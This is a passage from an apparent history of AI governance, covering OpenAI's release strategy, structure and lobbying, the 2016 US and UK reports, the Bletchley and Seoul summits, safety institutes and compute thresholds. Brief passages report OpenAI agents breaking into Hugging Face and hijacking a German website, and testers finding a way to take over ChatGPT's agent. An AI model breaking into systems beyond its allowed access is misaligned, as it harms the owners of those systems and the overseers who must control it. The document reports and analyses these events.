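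In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, published that February, OpenAI defended frequent releases. It argued that a gradual transition to AGI would give the public and policymakers time to understand the technology and write rules for it while the stakes were fairly low. Developers would learn how people actually misuse their products, and society would have more than one chance to get things right. OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of releasing could come to outweigh the benefits, for instance if releases accelerated an unsafe race, and said it would then change its plans significantly.

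The defence is partly convincing, because millions of people tried ChatGPT and governments that had ignored a decade of warnings began to hold hearings. But it justifies releasing the models a company already has, and is little help in deciding how fast the company should train the next one, since a developer could release every model promptly and still leave two years between them.

The incidents of 2026 exposed a further limit to learning from customers' use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and customers can't reveal a danger that arises before the product reaches them. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios column, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic now believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If they are right, the balance has shifted as OpenAI foresaw, and the company can no longer learn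 about its most dangerous systems by selling them.

Amodei had led research on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. In late 2020 and early 2021, he, his sister Daniela, Clark, Chris Olah and several other colleagues left to found Anthropic. Amodei has since said the group believed that models would keep improving as they grew, that size alone would not make them safe, and that pursuing their own vision made more sense than arguing with somebody else's.

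But Anthropic kept OpenAI's premises that safety researchers need the most capable models and that a careful company in the lead can get others to follow its example. OpenAI had accepted the risks of leading so that a careful developer would be ahead, and some of its most safety-minded staff concluded that this developer should be a different company. Anthropic may have raised safety standards, as when it published a safety framework in September 2023, three months before OpenAI did. But the split also added another well-funded competitor, so the criticism that OpenAI tightened the race applies to Anthropic too.

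### What became of OpenAI's safeguards

*Planning for AGI and Beyond* also named three features of OpenAI's structure meant to keep its incentives right: the promise to help a safer rival, a cap on investors' returns, and a nonprofit in overall control. All three came under strain within about three years.

The cap dated from March 2019, when OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. A cap that high would make no difference to an ordinary business, but it would matter if AGI produced a large share of the world's wealth. OpenAI said the cap removed the temptation to chase unlimited profit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and much more later.

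The nonprofit's control failed its main test in November 2023. Four of the board's six members dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them but citing no particular safety decision. Two of the four, Helen Toner of CSET and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and Toner had once worked at Open Philanthropy, which had gained a board seat with its 2017 grant to OpenAI. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Besides loyalty, they had a financial motive, since a planned sale of staff shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

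The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff stay, and without the staff and Microsoft's computers they would have controlled very little. According to press reports, the board also approached Anthropic about a merger during those days, and Amodei declined. That may be the closest OpenAI has come to the Charter's idea of joining a safety-conscious rival, although the Charter envisaged a rival close to building AGI, and the directors were dealing with the collapse of their own company.

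Altman's side later planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company. OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a different reorganisation that October. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the result. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The Foundation received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, which puts the value of the whole company at roughly $500 billion. Microsoft holds about 27%, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%.

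With the cap gone, all shareholders now gain in proportion to their holdings, however valuable the company becomes. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The Foundation may become richer than any charity in history, whereas under the old structure it might have received nothing until investors had taken their full returns. But if AGI proves as valuable as OpenAI expects, investors will keep gains that would once have gone to the nonprofit, which brings back the temptation the cap was meant to remove.

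The Foundation still appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the people who are supposed to restrain the business also help run it. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, but attends the company's meetings without a vote. OpenAI now also lists Paul Christiano, who helped develop training by human feedback, as a Foundation director.

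OpenAI also changed how it described itself. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings. In 2018 OpenAI deleted a sentence about openly sharing its plans and capabilities. In 2024 it cut almost everything except the aim of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The cuts included the word "safely" and the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The remaining sentence follows the mission in the 2018 Charter almost word for word, so the loss of "safely" is less serious than it looks. But the tax authorities can judge a charity by the mission it files, and the shorter statement gave them less to use.

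Altman's *Our principles*, published in April 2026, covers much of the same ground as the Charter.

| Subject | Charter, 2018 | Principles, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A safer rival close to AGI | Stop competing and assist it | No such promise; OpenAI expects to work with governments and other developers on serious problems before proceeding |
| Openness | Publish most research for now, and less later | Put capable AI in the hands of as many people as possible |
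| Concentrated power | Avoid uses that unduly concentrate it | Give everyone access, and leave key decisions to democratic processes |
| Safety | Research on making AGI safe | The same research, plus iterative deployment and defences across society |
| Changes to the rules | Not mentioned | Be open about when, how and why they change |

AGI comes up 12 times in the Charter and twice in the principles. Desmarais concludes in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer project. OpenAI has not formally withdrawn its promise to do so and still has the Charter on its website. But Altman did not explain why the principles leave the promise out, even though he promised in the same text to be transparent about such changes.

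The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* notes that Altman contrasts a few companies controlling superintelligence with ordinary people having access to it, but leaves out a world of many competing providers. This omission lets OpenAI call itself a force for decentralisation while remaining a central supplier. In November 2026 OpenAI partly answered this criticism by endorsing a competitive market in which many companies can succeed.

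### What OpenAI asked of lawmakers

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI systems and withdraw licences from developers that broke its rules. He also wanted safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent audits. He asked senators not to burden small companies or open-source developers. His request attracted wide attention because most executives who appear before Congress resist regulation.

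OpenAI had made a different case to European officials. In June 2023 *Time* magazine published European Commission documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied in 2022 to weaken the EU's planned AI Act. OpenAI had argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, though people could put it to high-risk uses. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. OpenAI may have influenced that text, since it had lobbied officials directly before the vote, but Google and Microsoft had argued for much the same thing. In May 2023 Altman said publicly that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

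In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the most expensive models. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of the state. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, complained that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and then opposed it when a bill was proposed.

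A company can consistently prefer federal rules to state ones, but Congress was not close to passing a comparable law, so without the bill developers would in practice have no such rules. Anthropic, which had sought changes to the bill, decided after the amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Google, Meta and several members of Congress had also opposed it, so OpenAI's letter was probably not decisive.

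OpenAI next asked for protection from state laws in general. In its March 2025 advice on the Trump administration's AI plan, it proposed preemption, under which federal law would displace state laws on the same subject, for companies that voluntarily gave the federal government access to their models. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) observed that the leading companies had stopped "begging for regulation" and now talked about growth and beating China. The preemption request is the hardest to reconcile with Altman's testimony, because it would have removed binding duties in exchange for voluntary cooperation.

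Congress did not grant it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That November, OpenAI still held in *AI progress and recommendations* that AI at about the current level should face minimal new burdens and no "50-state patchwork", but it treated superintelligence as a separate problem.

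By June 2026 OpenAI had changed its position. Its policy agenda supported laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois (OpenAI, 2026). It asked Congress for a federal framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models. OpenAI still wanted federal law to preempt state laws on the same risks, but only once that framework was in place. It also reported that it had been the first American company to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act, which OpenAI had earlier lobbied to soften.

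OpenAI went further on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do. The rules would cover testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting, and would apply only to the few laboratories with the most capable systems. Lehane also wanted common measures of how close AI had come to improving itself without human help, and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Until Congress acted, he wanted states to adopt similar laws that it could later copy, an approach he called "reverse federalism".

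He endorsed four California bills, on independent assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots, and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of them, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. But The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents* reports that all four had already passed the legislature, and that Newsom signed two that same day. The endorsements came too late to influence any legislator's vote, and OpenAI gave up little by making them.

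### Regulatory capture or a change of mind

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to serve its own interests. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made this charge again in late 2026 when he attacked Amodei's plan for federal legislation. He says a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of safety rules, while companies that make many small, specialised models can't. The same argument would apply to similar proposals from OpenAI.

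Suppose audits, tests and the staff to manage them cost $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, and 40% for one with $50 million. But the smaller company would pay nothing if the law exempted it, as OpenAI proposes. Lehane also opposed using frontier rules to restrict open models, which are among OpenAI's cheaper competitors. If OpenAI mainly wanted to crush small rivals, it would ask for rules that applied to them.

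OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 doesn't fit the charge that it sought barriers to entry well either, since a company with that aim might have welcomed a bill aimed at expensive models. OpenAI's record from 2022 to 2025 looks more like an ordinary effort to avoid binding rules. It publicly favoured regulation that Congress was unlikely to pass soon, but resisted laws that governments were about to adopt.

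Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, offers another explanation, that OpenAI cares most about "who holds the pen". This explains why OpenAI has supported federal rules, state rules and industry standards at different times, and why, as Stan notes, it even asked California to toughen a law it had once fought. A company that expects regulation has good reason to help write it, and by November OpenAI did expect it. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, predicted that AI companies would face harsher treatment in Washington after the congressional elections. TVN24's *Limity dla sztucznej inteligencji. Nowy plan lidera* reports that OpenAI had been preparing proposals since August, including mandatory "speed limits" for the most powerful systems, and that Lehane hoped to shape the debate before the 2028 presidential election.

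Stan's explanation is hard to disprove, though, since almost any lobbying can be described as an attempt to write the rules. It is also compatible with sincerity. According to NDTV Profit, Altman wrote in November that limits on superintelligence were "not a natural position" for him because he loved technological acceleration. His words alone are little proof that he was sincere, but the incidents of that summer would have alarmed almost anyone responsible for the systems involved.

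The incidents can't explain the whole change, because OpenAI published its June agenda about seven weeks before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. By June several states had passed their own laws, and OpenAI could no longer avoid binding rules simply by opposing them. The incidents better explain why OpenAI made mandatory rules an urgent demand in September and added standards for stopping development.

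OpenAI's actions when it has something to lose are better evidence than its statements. Its pause in September was expensive, and a company that has paused gains if the law makes its rivals pause too. In November, OpenAI itself argued that shared standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind. Such standards would serve its own interests, but they would also make the race safer.

Other conduct counts against the company. Lehane proposed requiring developers to notify an organisation promptly in writing when their models break into its systems. Yet OpenAI had learned weeks earlier that its agents had hijacked a German website, and The Standard reports that officials kept this quiet. Brockman, OpenAI's president, had also helped fund a political group that opposes restrictive AI rules. OpenAI says the gift was personal, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards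 as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), but critics reasonably ask how much he wants the law his company is requesting.

OpenAI appears to have resisted binding rules while it could and accepted them when they became likely. Its leaders then seem to have become more worried by what their own systems did. A bill now before the House may help to distinguish this worry from political calculation. In November 2026 one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed rewriting it so that stronger state laws on frontier AI would survive. OpenAI asked for the opposite in its June agenda, so supporting Trahan's version would mean giving up a protection from state rules that the company has sought since 2025.

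## From the 2016 White House report to the Bletchley summit

In the summer of 2016, almost seven years before Altman asked the Senate for licences, the OpenAI researcher Ian Goodfellow suggested that public money could help scientists learn how to align AI systems with their users' values before serious problems arose. He was answering a request for information from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. The office received 161 replies and held five public workshops, so its officials heard the safety organisations' case long before ChatGPT was released. A committee of the British Parliament was hearing the same case at the time, but neither country set up an office to deal with dangers from the most capable AI until 2023.

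### Two reports published on the same day

MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes from the replies. Bostrom, writing for FHI, listed four problems researchers could start on immediately: scalable oversight, reward hacking, the off switch, and learning what people want. Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted machine-learning researchers to think more like computer security staff, who try to break into their own systems to find weaknesses. Huw Price, a co-founder of CSER, also replied.

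Other replies played down the danger. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre blamed fears of rogue AI on the idea that machines can become sentient, although Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on sentience. Stephen Smith of AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, wrote that most of them were sceptical about superintelligence, but he also asked for money to create a discipline of AI safety engineering. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and high-school debate clubs. He argued that government should stay calm and cited OpenAI as a sign that the private sector was already ahead on the serious questions, although its founders had created it partly because they feared strong AI.

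US officials mostly sided with the sceptics. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 12 October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council judged that general AI was at least decades away and concluded that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". The council reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It should address existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund some research on longer-term capabilities.

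That reasoning works for research grants, which are cheap and useful whether or not the danger is real, but not for measures that make sense only if it is, such as a power to inspect a developer's most capable model or stop its training. Nobody needed that power in 2016, but the council gave later officials no way to tell when they would need it, beyond advice to keep monitoring the field.

The report's forecast was also less well supported than it seemed. In the covering letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called it very unlikely that machines would match people's general intelligence by 2036. Yet the council also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with that forecast. The council gave more weight to the field's history of failed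 predictions. For example, Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

President Obama expressed a similar view in an interview with *Wired*. He thought there was some sense in watching for signs of general intelligence, and expected that if people saw it coming, their children or grandchildren would have time to work out what to do.

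MIRI called the council's report "very promising". On the five levels of influence, it clearly counts as attention. The council cited a MIRI paper and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and it recommended the kind of long-term research that Bostrom and Goodfellow had asked for. But Obama left office three months later, and his successor's AI policy concentrated on keeping America ahead. Hibbard objected in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) that the officials had repeated a comparison between AI and mobile computing, when the evolution of the human brain was a closer comparison. He suspected that they knew this and didn't want to alarm the public.

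The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published its own report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), on the same day. The committee had opened an inquiry because the government, when asked, could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The report drew on 67 written submissions and 12 witnesses. FHI, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project, a related policy group, submitted evidence jointly.

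FHI's Owen Cotton-Barratt also appeared in person, and told MPs that the average expert saw an even chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance in the 2020s (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016). He advised them not to try to settle the long-term questions yet, but he wanted their rules for existing technology to keep working if systems became radically more capable.

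Some of the committee's wording probably came from Cotton-Barratt, who had said that Britain was "world-leading" in research on these questions and had "the intellectual leadership". The committee concluded that Britain was "world-leading" in considering the implications of AI and could provide "global intellectual leadership". The similarity is good evidence that his words reached the report, but weaker evidence that he changed the committee's view, since MPs are usually willing to praise their own country.

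The committee's main proposal was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which would set out principles and advise on any regulation needed to limit the technology's progress. In their joint evidence, the institutes had asked for something like Mary Warnock's commission, which examined the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. They can claim only part of the credit, because Nick Jennings, speaking for the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, had also cited Warnock's commission as a model, and the innovation foundation Nesta had published a similar proposal that February.

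The committee's chapter on ethics dealt mostly with biased decisions, privacy, liability and autonomous weapons, and the committee thought it was too soon for sector-wide rules. Its interim chair, Tania Mathias, said that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars*, according to WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016).

The government responded in January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. The Royal Society (2017) welcomed the government's signal that it would draw on expert advice, but ministers never set up the commission that the committee had described. In 2018 they instead created a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which Parliament had helped to bring about. The centre worked mainly on data and algorithmic bias, not the problem that FHI had raised with Parliament.

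### Competition with China, and one sentence about AGI

The next large American inquiry, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), treated AI as a contest. Congress created it through the defence act for 2019. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and the commissioners included senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Jason Matheny, the first director of CSET, was also a commissioner, so the network that Open Philanthropy funded was represented.

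NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) has chapters on emerging threats, warfare, intelligence, technical talent and "justified confidence" in AI systems. The commissioners approved the final version in March 2021. According to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021), they wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and asked for substantial investment to preserve a shrinking American lead. NSCAI supplied draft legislative language and a table of funding recommendations to make it easier for Congress to act.

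Safety researchers could welcome the commission's attention to testing, since an unreliable weapon is dangerous whatever one thinks about superintelligence. But the commission's overall aim was to speed up American AI, and a government that believes it is in a race has a strong reason to reject any proposal to slow down. Matheny's seat is evidence that the safety organisations had access, but it is hard to find a main recommendation that they had asked for and the generals had not.

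Britain's National AI Strategy, published that September, was also mostly about growth, skills and investment, but in it the government promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Few people outside the safety field spoke of "non-aligned" AI in 2021, and researchers from FHI and CSER had helped to write *Future Proof*, the report on extreme risks, three months earlier. This is the clearest case before ChatGPT of safety researchers influencing the wording of policy, though the promise came with no new office or budget.

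American officials were using the word "safety" differently. The US government's best-known statement on safe AI at the time was the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, about eight weeks before ChatGPT. It addressed present-day harms, and its first principle was "safe and effective systems". *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) explains that safety there meant independent audits, narrow limits on the use of data, and protection from harms such as discrimination.

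### Britain in 2023, month by month

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Less than a year later, the British government had moved on from its policy of waiting and hosted an international summit.

| Month in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | A government white paper leaves AI to existing regulators, with no new law; FLI publishes its call for a pause |
| April | Ministers announce £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT |
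| May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets Altman, Amodei and Hassabis; the published account of the meeting mentions "existential threats" |
| June | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety and puts the investor Ian Hogarth in charge of the taskforce; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise it early access to models |
| July | Britain chairs the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI |
| August | The government chooses Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War |
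| September | The taskforce, now called the Frontier AI Taskforce, names its advisers and first partners |
| October | Sunak announces an AI Safety Institute |
| November | 28 countries and the EU sign the Bletchley Declaration, and the institute takes over from the taskforce |

The taskforce changed its purpose as well as its name. When ministers announced the £100 million in April, they talked mainly about Britain building and adopting its own foundation models, and compared the taskforce to the one that had bought Covid vaccines. By September its staff were preparing to test other companies' models for dangerous abilities.

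Hogarth probably had a lot to do with this. In April he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* that called for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI" and disclosed that he had invested in Anthropic. Sunak therefore knew about Hogarth's views and his investment when he appointed him two months later.

Hogarth recruited heavily from the safety field. Bengio and Paul Christiano joined the advisory board. David Krueger, the Cambridge researcher who had written *ARCHES* with Critch, helped set up the research programme. Jade Leung, who had started out in FHI's governance team, came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving later came from Google DeepMind to direct research. The taskforce's first partners included the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, the testing arm of the Alignment Research Center, so Christiano was advising a body that worked with his own organisation.

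The taskforce's board included safety researchers, but also a deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Security officials would have worried about hacking and biological weapons even without any theory of superintelligence.

In a speech on 26 October, Sunak warned that in the most extreme case people might lose control of AI completely, and he read out the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction. This is an unusually clear example of a head of government using a campaign group's wording. He told people not to lose sleep over the risk and said that Britain would not rush to regulate. He also announced the institute and argued that companies should not be left to assess their own work.

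The countries that met at Bletchley on 1 and 2 November included the United States and China. In the declaration they recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and they agreed to keep meeting. None of them accepted an obligation to impose anything on developers. The declaration also mentioned bias and privacy, which made it easier to sign. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough that groups with different aims can cooperate on it without agreeing what it means.

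Some participants noticed the disagreement. Vice President Kamala Harris, in London for the summit, described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs and asked, "is that not existential for her?" That same week, President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI, and the US government announced its own AI safety institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

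### ChatGPT as a rival explanation

The release of ChatGPT explains the timing better than anything the safety organisations did. Bostrom and Cotton-Barratt had made much the same case in 2016 to officials who listened but did little. By the spring of 2023 ministers, journalists and voters had used a chatbot that could write a passable essay, and had seen from GPT-4 how quickly the next model could improve on it. Sunak also had motives unrelated to extinction. He was interested in technology, and a summit gave Britain an international role after Brexit.

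The release of ChatGPT helped prompt government action, but it should be counted mainly as a commercial event. OpenAI did not release the chatbot to get a safety institute set up in London. The safety field did contribute to ChatGPT, because OpenAI made it usable with the training method that Christiano and his colleagues developed.

The release of ChatGPT can't explain the form that British policy took, because other governments reacted to it in other ways. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month over privacy. China issued rules in the summer of 2023 that made providers of generative AI responsible for its content, including political content. The European Parliament added duties for general-purpose models to a law it was already writing. Britain paid people to find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or could escape its developers' control.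 Britain was also home to FHI, CSER, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Google DeepMind, and its government had already mentioned non-aligned AGI in its AI strategy.

This comparison covers only four cases, which differ in many other ways, but Britain's plans from before the summer support it. The March white paper, published four months after ChatGPT's release, mentioned existential risk only in passing and relied on existing regulators. The April funding was for British models. If ChatGPT alone had determined the policy, these first responses should have resembled the later ones. Between April and September the government heard from the letter-writers and from Hinton, and it handed the taskforce to people who shared their concern.

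The laboratories' influence is harder to isolate. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis met Sunak six days before they signed the extinction statement, so he heard about existential threats from the companies and from campaigners at almost the same time. The executives could also accept the policy he chose, a government institute that tests models by invitation. Such testing takes some of a developer's staff time, whereas a licensing requirement can stop a product. Britain accepted FLI's assessment of the risks without adopting the moratorium it had asked for.

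Without the safety organisations, Britain would probably still have spent heavily on AI in 2023, and Sunak might well have held a summit, but it would more likely have been about investment, jobs and disinformation. The organisations supplied the summit's subject, much of the vocabulary and many of the staff. The decision to make everything voluntary suited the companies, and Sunak's government had already preferred that approach before he met them.

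### From Seoul to the renamed institutes

The most consequential idea to come out of Bletchley can be traced to ARC Evals. In 2023 its staff proposed that developers should say in advance which dangerous abilities they would test for, and what they would do when a model had them. Anthropic published the first such policy that September. A month later the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety practices, and listed "responsible capability scaling" first.

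At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Musk's xAI, Mistral in France and Zhipu in China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, with thresholds above which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

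OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before Seoul, so the commitments made there don't explain theirs. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon first published theirs in February 2025, all within days of the deadline, and the timing strongly suggests that the commitments changed their conduct without any law. The change was modest, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own compliance. Mistral and several others missed the deadline, and no government penalised them.

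Testing also started slowly. In April 2024 Politico reported that many companies had not given the British institute access to their most advanced models before release. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies were waiting for Britain and the United States to agree on common procedures. Later that year, the British and American institutes jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Congress had allocated the American institute $10 million in March 2024, less than a tenth of what Britain had first promised its taskforce.

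Other countries copied the model. At Seoul, ten governments and the EU agreed to form a network of safety institutes, but the members had little in common beyond the name. Singapore renamed a digital trust centre it had founded in 2022. Japan's institute had about 23 staff. Only the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, could compel a developer to hand over information or fine it for refusing.

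Governments soon moved away from the word "safety". At the Paris summit in February 2025, which France called the AI Action Summit, Vice President JD Vance urged governments to put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, and the Trump administration had scrapped plans to send staff from the American safety institute. That month Britain's safety institute became the AI Security Institute, and the government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In December the international network also replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement" and "evaluation".

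After both institutes were renamed, Britain's kept its staff and its work on catastrophic risks but dropped subjects that had never been central to it. The American centre also kept testing models, but the Commerce Department gave it the extra job of guarding US companies against burdensome foreign rules. Describing dangerous AI as a security problem may have protected both bodies from politicians who disliked the word "safety", but it also moved them further from the people Harris had in mind.

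The British institute now coordinates the international network. It tests whether frontier models can hack, help with chemical and biological weapons, and act without human control, and it attacks their safeguards to see how long they hold. It gives away Inspect, the software it uses for many of these tests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute found that the best models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from around a tenth in early 2024.

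In 2016 officials had to rely on surveys of researchers to estimate how fast AI was improving. The institute can now measure some of that progress, and it can also get faults fixed. In 2025 OpenAI gave both institutes access to its ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. The American centre found a way for an attacker to take control of the agent that worked in about half of attempts, and OpenAI fixed the fault within one business day. But OpenAI had given the testers access voluntarily. Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but named no bill for them in its first legislative programme.

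In October 2026 the American centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration planned to move three of its officials to the White House. About ten years earlier, a White House council had advised that superintelligence should have little effect on policy. The new name shows how far superintelligence has risen on the government's agenda, but it does not give the centre power to stop a release.

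## Compute thresholds in Biden's 2023 order and the EU AI Act

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest AI models to report to the US government. In that order, he went further than the governments that met at Bletchley two days later. In December, European Union negotiators agreed on heavier duties for much the same companies. Both texts use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to define which models they cover. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

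### Counting the operations

A language model contains parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or parts of words. Engineers estimate its training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer uses two, a multiplication and an addition, to predict the next token. It uses about four more to work out how to change the parameter to improve the prediction.

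A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would use 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations in training. That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but only about a third of the American threshold of 10^26, so the developer would have had extra duties under the EU Act but no reporting duty under the American order. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, is one real model close to this example. It had 405 billion parameters, and Meta put its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

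Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip that many developers used for training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a thousand of these chips would need about a year to reach the EU's threshold, and ten thousand would need about a year to reach the one in Biden's order. In practice they would take longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

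### From a research paper to Biden's order

The figure of 10^26 had appeared in July 2023 in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. They worried that training can give a model dangerous abilities that nobody expects, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Once the model is public, its developer may be unable to prevent misuse, so they wanted regulators to know about a model before its developer had finished it.

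Because a model can't be tested before it exists, Anderljung and colleagues suggested in an appendix a rule that developers could apply in advance. It would treat any foundation model as potentially dangerous if its training took more than a set amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 operations. They estimated that a training run of that size would cost about $100 million or more, so the rule would spare universities and small companies. They weren't fully satisfied with any of the definitions they considered, and noted that this one would miss a growing number of dangerous models as training methods improved.

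The paper had 24 contributors. Markus Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, formerly part of FHI. Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe and Miles Brundage were at OpenAI, and others worked at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, CSER and the Brookings Institution. Staff of companies the rules would cover therefore helped write the proposal. The contributors warned that rules based on industry expertise could end up favouring industry.

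They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and ways to enforce compliance, possibly including licences. Biden imposed the reporting. His order, in the text printed by the Federal Register (2023), used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the government about:

- training that they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from attack;
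- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find out what harm it could do.

Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, these duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The order gave nobody the power to refuse a licence or stop a training run.

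The paper came out before the order and gave the same main threshold, 10^26 operations, so the order may have drawn on it. But a shared round power of ten is weak evidence of copying. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so anyone who wanted to cover only the next generation of models would probably have picked 10^26. The White House also used the term "dual-use foundation models" rather than the paper's "frontier AI".

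Personal connections are better evidence of influence. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, had worked at CSET. Jason Matheny's claim that RAND had informed a coming executive action was almost certainly about this order. But in July, OpenAI, Google and five other companies had already promised the White House to test their models before release and share information about risks, so the administration was moving towards some kind of reporting anyway. The safety organisations and their allies in the laboratories probably had more influence on how the order determined which models to cover than on the decision to ask for reports.

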